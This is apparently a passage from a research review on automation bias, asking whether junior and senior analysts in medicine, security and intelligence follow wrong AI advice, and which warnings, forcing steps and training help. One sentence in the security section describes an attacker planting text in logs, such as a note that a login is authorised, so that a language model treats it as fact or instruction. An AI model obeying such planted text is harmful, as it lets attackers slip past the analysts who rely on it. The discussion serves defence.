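These findings compare different clinicians, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. Some overrides are also justified, such as when a doctor dismisses a repeated warning about a drug combination that her patient has taken safely for years. Drug alerts concern the doctor's own orders, so the findings show how people treat warnings but not how well they catch an AI's errors.

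The timing of a warning also matters. In the 2026 interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A security analyst might likewise dismiss a warning that appears as soon as she opens an alert, before she has reached the claim the warning is about.

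### Written reasons

Writing a reason takes more effort than clicking to acknowledge a warning, and researchers have tested this requirement in trials of antibiotic prescribing. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes the pilot trial, in which an alert appeared when a doctor prescribed an antibiotic for certain respiratory infections. The alert summarised the guideline and asked for a reason, which other clinicians would be able to read in the patient's record. A doctor who left the box empty could still prescribe, but the record would show that she had given no justification. If she cancelled the prescription, she did not need to write anything.

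The pilot found no effect, but it was too small to rule one out. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29). It also reports that in a larger trial, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with written reasons than without (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

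Prescribing in the control group also fell, by 11 points over the 18 months. The American Academy of Family Physicians attributes this to doctors knowing that researchers were observing them. A short course on the guidelines, which participants took beforehand, may also have contributed.

The prompt may have worked for several reasons. According to *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, which sets out the trial's design, a request for justification signals that experts don't recommend the prescription. Doctors may also have wanted to avoid leaving a weak excuse in a record that colleagues could read, or they may have found it quicker to cancel the prescription than to explain it.

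If convenience was part of the cause, the effect of requiring a reason depends on which choice requires one. In the antibiotic trials, the easier choice was the one the guideline recommended. If analysts had to give a reason only when they overruled an AI tool, accepting its advice would become easier, which could increase automation bias. To reduce over-reliance, they would have to give a reason when they accept an output that carries a warning.

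*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a planned trial that will ask doctors for a written reason when they make certain risky opioid prescriptions for patients whom a model has identified as being at elevated risk of overdose. Limiting the requests to these patients should avoid many unnecessary prompts. But when the model overestimates a patient's risk, the extra effort will also discourage a prescription that may be appropriate.

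Persell and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, tried more strongly worded alerts for tests and treatments that older patients rarely need. The alert for a PSA blood test for prostate cancer read "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends," according to ConsultantLive. It also described possible harms and warned doctors that the record would show if they went ahead without a justification.

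Over 18 months, annual PSA tests per 100 patients fell by 8.7 more in clinics with the alerts than in the other clinics, from a starting rate of about 25. Unnecessary urine tests fell by 5.5 more, from about 24. The alerts combined information about harm, professional norms and accountability, so the trial can't show how much the request for a reason contributed.

Some of these effects ended when the prompts stopped. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* reports that PSA testing rose again in the year after the alerts stopped, although urine testing stayed lower than in the control group. In the antibiotic trial, doctors who had written reasons were no longer doing significantly better than the control group a year later. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, only the group of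 doctors who had seen how their prescribing compared with that of top performers still did better. Asking for a reason may therefore remind doctors at the moment of decision without teaching them a lasting habit.

### Questions before the output

Showing analysts evidence at a hard stop doesn't ensure that they understand it. In the previous section's experiment on sources, even people who opened a link usually gave the wrong answer when the AI was wrong.

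It is harder to answer questions about the content without thinking than it is to acknowledge a warning. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group had to do both.

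The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of question may be ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an organisation that chose between the designs by asking its analysts might pick the less effective one.

In the VPN example, a question about assumptions could be "Which log entry shows that this address belongs to the VPN?" To answer it properly, the junior would have to find the entry. A "what if" question might lead him to think about what an attacker would do next without questioning the wrong address.

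### Thinking before seeing the advice

These questions are examples of cognitive forcing, interface steps that interrupt quick acceptance so that people think for themselves. Much of the recent work follows *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), in which 199 online workers had to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

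Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced one of three forcing steps: they had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The results below show how often participants identified the right ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
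| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the three forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing its advice. The steps did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no sign that answering first was better than waiting.

Forcing had almost no effect on accuracy across all the meals. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that it also made people rely less on the AI when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the table suggests that accuracy with right advice fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been wrong on only 10% of meals and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have reduced overall accuracy by two or three percentage points. The published averages are too uncertain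 to give an exact figure, but they show why such steps suit unreliable AI, or cases where missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with high and low "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that forcing mainly helped the high group. With forcing, the share who followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the low group, though the second fall was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups is less clear than it looks from these figures, because both got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 points respectively. The high group's advantage was clearer on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement.

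*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested another kind of forcing, in which explanations left out part of the AI's reasoning so that people had to work out the rest. These partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, so making people do more of the work is not always better.

In most of the reliance experiments described earlier, people also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and many still abandoned correct answers. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority's research lab, adds that people who have already decided may find it hard to change their minds. Answering first could therefore worsen under-reliance among experienced analysts who are already reluctant to take advice.

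People also tend to dislike forcing steps. In Buçinca's experiment, participants handled wrong advice worst when they used the designs they liked and trusted most. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may be more willing than consumers to accept forcing steps.

### Juniors and seniors

de Vries, Franke and Schrills, in *Can Less Be More?*, compared 11 doctors with 10 medical students on forearm fractures in children, using two systems. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment. The other gave feedback on the options that users chose to test, which left more of the thinking to them. The researchers built errors into 3 of the 12 cases.

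On those cases, the students tended to do worse when they had to test options themselves, while the doctors did slightly better. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), so the experiment doesn't establish de Vries and colleagues' suggestion that only novices over-rely on the second system. The idea is plausible, though, because someone who doesn't know which options to test may gain little from being asked to test them.

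*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, so professional training did not protect the clinicians from the AI's bias. When the AI gave only a descriptive flag, with no recommendation, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions. A warning that describes a problem may therefore be safer than one that recommends an action, for experts as well as novices.

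Override rates are little help in judging the effect of seniority. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners accepted more drug alerts than physicians, but both accepted few (0.9% and 0.2%), and the two professions did not differ significantly on reminders. They are also different jobs, not junior and senior levels of the same one. The trials that asked clinicians for written reasons compared clinics with and without prompts, so their main results can't show whether senior clinicians ignored the prompts more often.

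Answering first might even help seniors more. In the hypothetical example in the first section, wrong advice overturned five of the junior's correct answers and nine of the senior's, out of 100 alerts each. If answering first halved those losses, it would save two or three correct answers for the junior and four or five for the senior. The junior would benefit more only if it also led him to examine the logs more carefully and improved his first answers.

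### A better decision or a record of who made it

Organisations also use acknowledgement to record that a particular person saw a warning and went ahead. This can shift blame to juniors without helping them recognise attacks. Suppose a junior analyst handles 80 alerts in an eight-hour shift, each with a warning that he must click past. He has six minutes for each alert, and most of the warnings are false. If one of the alerts he closes turns out to be an attack, the log will show that he acknowledged the warning, but not how little time he had or how many false warnings came before it.

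Kupfer's experiment supports this objection, since telling people they were responsible did not make them check more. Barot describes responsibility as a burden on the person who decides, which fits the earlier point that a junior analyst may feel safer following the AI than overruling it.

Accountability may still work when it concerns a specific decision. Kupfer's participants read a general message about responsibility, whereas the doctors in the antibiotic trial had to justify a particular prescription in a record that colleagues could read. A record can also protect junior analysts by showing that they opened the logs, doubted the summary and asked a senior analyst for help.

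Written reasons can also show an organisation what is wrong with its warnings. In one trial, prompts intended to reduce unnecessary diabetes medication for older patients did not change what doctors did. To find out why, researchers studied doctors' comments explaining why they disagreed with the prompts, first in *When Nudges Don't Budge* and later in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*.

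This reply is convincing for written reasons but much weaker for clicks, which give no explanation to learn from. A click also isn't good evidence that someone thought about the warning. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, point out that there is no simple way to assess whether people engage mentally with a decision they make with a machine's help. Even a written reason may only repeat the AI's argument, as many explanations did in Anthropic's trial.

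The benefits of a record also depend on how the organisation uses it. Juniors may gain from it if managers read the reasons, remove warnings that analysts repeatedly reject for good cause, and note workload alongside each decision. If managers open the record only after something has gone wrong, they will mainly use it to find someone to blame.

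## Do findings from medicine apply to security, intelligence and military analysts?

Security, intelligence and military analysts probably show the same general pattern as medical staff, among whom juniors follow more wrong advice than seniors but seniors follow some too. The size of the gap may differ, because real attacks are much rarer among security alerts than disease is among patients, analysts often never learn whether they were right, and an adversary may be trying to fool both them and the AI. Security staff tell researchers that less expert analysts trust AI more, but there seem to be no published error rates to confirm this.

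### Four differences between the tasks

| | Medical images | Security alerts | Intelligence questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a right answer? | Usually | Usually, but some verdicts are judgement calls | Sometimes |
| When do analysts learn it? | After a biopsy or later scan | Often never, once they close an alert | Months or years later, if ever |
| How rare are true threats? | About 2% of patients in the aneurysm example | About 0.01% of alerts at one large centre | Varies by question |
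| Does an adversary shape the data? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

Military identification resembles medicine on the first point. In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues gave participants enough visual information for a verifiable answer in all but the hardest rounds. Security verdicts are less clear-cut. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's verdicts with analysts' on 108 real alerts and found seven outright disagreements. One was a clear AI error, but either verdict was defensible in the other six. Four of those six involved suspicious traffic that the firewall had already blocked, which the AI called malicious while the analysts closed the alerts as harmless.

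Many intelligence questions, such as what a foreign leader intends, have no answer that analysts can check at the time. An analyst who adopts an AI's answer to such a question may be showing deference, as in Anthropic's trial, rather than automation bias in the strict sense.

Slow feedback probably makes people in every field worse at judging when to rely on a system, because they can't learn which outputs to distrust. In security work, an analyst who escalates a false alarm will usually hear about it from a colleague, but one who wrongly closes an alert may hear nothing until the attacker does visible damage.

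The 0.01% figure comes from measurements at a single large security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite it in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* as an example of the base-rate problem, in which even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare enough.

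Suppose a centre gets a million alerts a month, of which 100 are real attacks, and an AI correctly classifies 99% of the attacks and 99% of the harmless alerts. It will flag 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless alerts, so only about one flagged alert in 100 will be a real attack. It will label about 990,000 alerts harmless, and one of those will be a real attack.

An analyst who closed 80 of those "harmless" alerts every shift would typically work for more than 50 years before seeing the AI make a mistake. He could not learn from experience that the AI misses attacks, even though the centre would miss one every month. Experiments in which the AI is often wrong, such as the mammography one, can't show whether a senior analyst would stay alert through thousands of correct verdicts.

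The adversary matters because it can concentrate the AI's errors where they do the most harm. An attacker, unlike a tumour, can try different methods until one looks harmless to the classifier. A confidence score that was well calibrated on last year's alerts may then be wrong about the alerts that matter most. An attacker could also plant text in a log, such as a note that a login is authorised, so that a language model treats it as fact or as an instruction. Ndichu and colleagues warn that overworked analysts rely too much on the severity scores their tools assign, which creates blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit.

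### Do experts show less bias in their own work?

There is some reason to think that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias among professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their own. In the three that gave experts a task from their own job, the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on their own kind of task. (The three groups add up to ten studies, not nine, so there is a counting error somewhere.)

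Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people who gain nothing from a task do the minimum and accept whatever the AI recommends. This is plausible, but experts doing their own work also have more skill than online workers, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of skill from that of motivation. Familiarity with a task doesn't guarantee protection from automation bias either, as the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment showed.

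The survey also gives a reason to expect more bias in intelligence work. Most of the studies that found automation bias used what Ziadeh and Knoche call prognostic tasks, in which people predict the future from incomplete data, as when forecasting a coup. Their other category, diagnostic tasks, covers questions about the past or present that have a verifiable answer and nearly all the relevant data, as in many medical-image studies. Security triage falls between the two, because the event has already happened but the logs may not contain enough information to explain it. Professional motivation might therefore reduce bias in these fields while the difficulty of the questions increases it.

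### What security staff say about over-reliance

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from security operations centres in 17 organisations. The interviewees had all used large language models, and they included seven analysts as well as engineers, managers and staff who test defences by attacking them. They rated five risks of using language models, and over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview. Their main fear was that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and let an attack through.

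Most participants attributed over-reliance on AI to people rather than to the technology. They named lack of expertise as one cause, saying that analysts with limited knowledge of the field trust automated suggestions more than senior analysts do. They also cited time pressure, exhaustion, habit, persuasive but wrong explanations, and a weaker sense of responsibility when analysts share the decision with the AI. One manager described people who skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it "again and again" until the AI is making more and more of the decisions.

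This is informed opinion, but Thurner and colleagues did not measure anyone's errors. Senior staff may notice over-reliance more easily in juniors than in themselves, although a few participants admitted they did not always check the AI's output. The researchers put over-reliance on the list of risks, which may have made it more prominent. People who volunteer for a study of language models may also not be typical.

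Some of the interview participants thought language models were most useful to junior staff, while others argued that only experts could reliably spot the models' mistakes. One engineer's company had given juniors an AI that answers questions about its systems, and he was pleased that they now asked it "instead of us". This saves seniors time, but they may lose a chance to notice that a junior has misunderstood something.

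Participants proposed many safeguards, including confidence indicators, cited sources, training, and review by a second person or a second AI. Human review was already standard practice for many, but the other measures were mostly plans. For example, nearly everyone mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up relevant documents before it answers, but only one participant reported using it. Participants disagreed about explanations. Many wanted to see the AI's reasoning and sources, but one engineer pointed out that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

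A majority wanted the AI to err on the side of false alarms, because a missed attack does more harm than an unnecessary check. When attacks are this rare, that approach can add many false alarms for each extra attack caught. If the AI in the example above caught all 100 attacks but wrongly flagged 5% of harmless alerts instead of 1%, each month it would catch one more attack and raise about 40,000 more false alarms, which would probably add to alert fatigue.

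### What analysts do with AI

Two studies recorded what security analysts did. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. The analysts mostly used GPT-4 to make sense of what they were seeing and gather context. According to Thurner and colleagues, 31% of the queries were about understanding commands, such as what a line of code on a suspect computer does. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that the analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions.

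Analysts who ask for an explanation rather than a verdict keep more control over the decision. But if GPT-4 wrongly explains that a command is routine maintenance, an analyst can still close the alert because of that error. A log of queries shows what analysts asked but not whether they believed the answers, so it can't show how often they relied on GPT-4 too much. GPT-4 is also an old model, and analysts may delegate more to the agents that have since replaced it.

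Banstola and colleagues studied one of these agents in the security operations centre of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the 14-month project. They built an AI "companion" that searched the centre's logs and other sources, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six other analysts used it on the 108 alerts mentioned earlier. They chose when to use it and decided what to file.

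| What the analyst kept | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the AI's text | 98 | 91% |
| The AI's verdict (harmless, uncertain or malicious) | 72 | 67% |
| The AI's recommendation | 74 | 69% |

The analysts accepted the AI's account of the evidence much more often than its judgement. In one case the AI invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found the mistake by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues think such behaviour suggests that concern about blind trust may be overstated.

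That conclusion is too optimistic, because nearly all the analysts' corrections made the AI's findings less alarming. They removed its recommended action on 34 alerts and never added one it hadn't proposed. The published counts also imply that they agreed with all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. Most alerts are harmless, so they may have been right every time, but nobody independently checked the verdicts. An attack that both the AI and the analyst missed would be recorded as agreement, so the study doesn't show how often the analysts made this most dangerous kind of error.

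The AI labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were about a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The AI rated this as suspicious, but the analysts knew that students at the university often run such tools, so they had good reason to overrule it. However, on 26 alerts they also deleted the AI's statement of uncertainty from the report, so a colleague who read the file later would not know that the AI had labelled the alert uncertain.

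One of Thurner's participants described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. A veteran who joined the company last week might make the same mistake, while a junior who had worked there for a year would recognise the backups. This suggests that expertise in security work depends heavily on knowledge of the particular organisation. Years in the profession may therefore predict resistance to wrong advice less well in security than in radiology, where a tumour looks much the same in every hospital.

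The analysts became much more willing to use the AI when its evidence was easy to check. In the first four weeks they used it on only three alerts, and some would not accept its text summaries of searches even when the summaries were correct. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and by the last four weeks analysts were using it on almost half of all alerts. A screenshot proves that the AI did not invent a search result, but it does not show what the AI failed to search for, such as the second account in the opening example.

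The study had no junior group. Managers gave access only to more experienced analysts, to reduce the risk that someone would miss an AI error. At this centre, "more experienced" meant at least six months in the job, which is as long as the junior analyst in the opening example had worked. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts, and one said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

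Thurner and colleagues propose the missing experiment, in which junior and senior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. The researchers would vary whether the model showed its reasoning, its sources or a confidence indicator.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

US intelligence analysts work under a rule that affects how they should read an AI's confidence score. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, distinguishes between likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen. Confidence is how much the analyst trusts the basis for that judgement, including the quality and quantity of the sources. For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

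| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. They can write "An attack this week is very unlikely", followed by "We have high confidence in this judgement because several reliable sources agree."

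An AI score can blur this distinction. Suppose an AI reads a set of reports and displays "Attack this week: 10%". This is a likelihood, but a hurried analyst might mistake it for low confidence and treat a fairly firm reassurance as a guess. If the AI instead displays the same estimate as "No attack expected, 90% confidence", the analyst might write "high confidence" even if the AI relied on one unreliable source. Neither number measures the quality of the sources, which is what the directive means by confidence.

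People had trouble with likelihood and confidence before AI was involved. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), completed around 2019 and released later, found that agencies used different criteria for confidence levels and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. It also found that senior officials were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared together. The paper argues that the two can't be fully separated, because it is nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgement. By the same logic, an analyst who sees a 90% score based on one doubtful source should doubt the 90% itself as well as adding "low confidence" to it.

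In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability that a judgement was right and letters for confidence in the source material. An AI tool could likewise show the probability of an event as a percentage and grade the evidence separately, but someone would have to test whether analysts found this clearer.

Experiments that give working intelligence analysts a mix of right and wrong AI advice are hard to find, and none seems to have compared junior and senior analysts. Agencies may have run such experiments in secret. For now, the argument that intelligence analysts show the same expertise gap as doctors relies on analogy with medicine.

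### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the rule that deals most directly with automation bias. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

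Even then, most of the analysts discussed here would benefit little from Article 14, because the Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and ordinary security triage probably does not count as high-risk.

The main international text for military users is a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It says states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their capabilities and limits, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify what the training should contain. That content matters because Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge of AI could make beginners rely on it more.

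ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for US intelligence agencies, makes staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings. It also requires AI tools to let analysts follow Directive 203. A few months earlier, the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, had called for an update to Directive 203 to make clear who owns the analysis.

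Permission to reject an AI's finding helps only analysts who have the time and knowledge to see that it is wrong. The directive also says that recipients of intelligence should normally be told when AI has produced or substantially influenced it. This notice would show that AI was involved, but not that an analyst had deleted a warning that the AI's finding was uncertain.

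## How far do these measures narrow the gap between junior and senior analysts?

No published experiment seems to show that confidence indicators, unsupported-claim flags or required acknowledgements narrow the gap between juniors and seniors in following wrong AI advice. Some experiments found a narrower gap on another outcome, but often because the more expert group moved towards the less expert one. There is also no good evidence that training narrows the gap. Juniors who hand their work to an AI may be slower to learn how to check it.

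### Measuring a change in the gap

A measure's effect on the gap is a difference of differences:

change in gap = (J₁ − S₁) − (J₀ − S₀)

J and S are the shares of wrong advice that juniors and seniors follow, with subscript 1 for results with the measure and 0 for results without it. The change in the gap between them is (J₁ − J₀) − (S₁ − S₀), the effect on juniors minus the effect on seniors. If juniors start with the higher rate, a negative result means the gap has narrowed, unless the change is large enough to reverse it.

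With these invented numbers, four different measures all change the gap by −10 points:

| | Juniors | Seniors | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Only juniors improve | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Only seniors get worse | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Everyone's errors halve | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Seniors improve more in proportion | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3.0 |

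If juniors and seniors receive equal amounts of wrong advice, the team follows 25%, 35%, 15% and 10% of it under the four measures. Under the measure with the lowest rate, 10%, juniors are three times as likely as seniors to make a mistake. Narrowing the gap is therefore not worth much as a goal in itself, and a study needs to report both groups' rates.

The choice between percentage points and ratios also affects the statistical results. The abstention experiment used logistic regression, which compares odds. In the last row, the ratio of juniors' odds to seniors' odds rises from 2.7 to 3.4, so the regression would show a wider gap even though the gap in percentage points halves.

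In the University of Pittsburgh's spell-checker study, the gap between stronger and weaker readers narrowed because the stronger readers' errors rose by more than the weaker readers' did.

### The gap in the abstention experiment

When the AI always gave advice, self-rated experts' acceptance of it was 35.2 points lower than everyone else's. When the AI withheld some advice, the gap was 14.8 points, a narrowing of 20.4 points (rough 95% range 2 to 39). About three quarters of the narrowing came from a rise in the experts' acceptance, and the rest from a fall in everyone else's.

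All the advice was correct, so the gap that narrowed was in under-reliance, not automation bias. If abstention also made experts more willing to accept wrong advice, the gap in automation bias would narrow too, but only because experts had become more prone to it.

The 20-point figure overstates even the benefit for under-reliance, because some participants had already chosen one of the two good options and gained nothing by switching to the other. Wolczynski and colleagues still found signs of a real improvement. Experts' acceptance rose more clearly when their first choice had been poor (p = 0.055) than when it had been good (p = 0.21). In an exploratory analysis, abstention also improved experts' final choices relative to everyone else's (p = 0.036).

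### What studies report by experience

Raees and Papangelis found in their review that studies of reliance often do not relate people's expertise to how they used the AI. They also found that several interventions had a neutral or negative effect on appropriate reliance.

A recent trial of a confidence indicator had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. These ratings were averages from three other language models. Physicians who saw them scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

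This is good evidence that such a display can help professionals when some advice is wrong. But the researchers planted the errors, which may be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes that language models tend to share. The trial's abstract gives one average for all the physicians, so it doesn't show whether juniors gained more than seniors.

The table shows the closest evidence for each type of measure:

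| Measure | Compared by expertise? | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the adviser's testing (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes, cadets and public | Changing an answer after advice | Gap of 3.2 points with "tested" label and 6.8 with "in testing", because cadets switched more |
| Uncertainty heatmap (Duan and colleagues) | Yes, three ranks of physician | Trust in the AI | Rose most among residents |
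| Confidence bar on security alerts (Rajhans) | No, analysts and students pooled | Correct classifications | Unknown |
| Accuracy rating and traffic light | No, one average for all physicians | Diagnostic score | Unknown |
| Abstention | Yes, by self-rated expertise | Accepting right advice | Narrowed, mostly because experts accepted more |
| Flags on unsupported claims | No | – | Unknown |
| Spell-checker marks | Yes, by students' verbal scores | Errors in a letter | Narrowed, because stronger readers got worse |
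| Click or written reason | No | – | Unknown |
| Testing options before the AI's feedback (de Vries and colleagues) | Yes, doctors and students | Performance when the AI was wrong | Widened if anything (p = 0.21) |

Only the last row compares how well people at different professional levels coped with wrong AI advice, and that result could easily be due to chance.

Other studies compare experience levels but test the effect of the AI's advice itself, so they show how a gap can arise but not how to narrow it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographic examinations before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heatmap. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among students and 13.4 among all participants. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.8 among all participants. The figures for all participants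 include the students, so the fall among the others must have been less than half the fall among students.

Making juniors more sceptical could also reduce their accuracy. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with online novices on tutoring decisions. The novices followed more wrong advice but were more accurate overall, because they also followed more of the right advice. If they had become as sceptical as the tutors, the gap in over-reliance would have closed, but they might have made more mistakes.

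### Does training narrow the gap?

Training could teach juniors some of what seniors have learned from experience. In an older flight-simulator study that Kupfer and colleagues describe, people who had been taught about automation bias and encouraged to check the system performed better than a control group. Two-person crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so a junior may not be much safer with a senior looking at the same screen.

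Letting trainees see the AI fail might be more effective than telling them it can. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A training exercise with frequent AI errors might therefore keep juniors alert, but the effect could fade once they return to a tool that is nearly always right.

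Training in AI does not fully protect people from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations for six cases. The other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six, and scored 14 points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

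Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so some of that difference may reflect help the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. The trial also had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The result therefore shows that a large problem remains after training, but not that training is useless.

The effect of training can also depend on how people judge their own performance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested whether a tutorial helped people rely on AI more appropriately and found no significant effect overall. The tutorial helped people who had overestimated their own performance and harmed those who had underestimated it. An overconfident junior might therefore benefit from such a tutorial while a senior who doubts herself might get worse, which would narrow the gap partly by lowering the senior's performance.

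West Point trains its cadets more extensively, teaching them about AI throughout their education. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than comparable members of the public. They were also more worried about AI's dangers and less inclined to think that it is more accurate than people. But Kahn and colleagues did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so the effect of the training is unknown.

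Medical schools have started to teach beginners about these risks. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. The pilot had no senior group, so it can't show whether training narrows the gap. A trial could measure this by randomly assigning both juniors and seniors to training or no training, then testing them on the same wrong advice. None of the training studies covered here did this.

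### Do juniors who work with AI learn to check it?

Junior analysts normally become senior by working through cases and finding out why they were wrong. If an AI does that work for them, they may finish more alerts but learn less from each.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers complete two tasks using a code library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper's own figure of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz implies a slightly smaller difference, about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

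The largest difference was on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and explain errors in code. Developers need this skill to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned it by running into more errors and fixing them alone.

The way people used the AI seemed to matter a lot:

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
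| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, people who kept asking the AI to check their code scored lowest.

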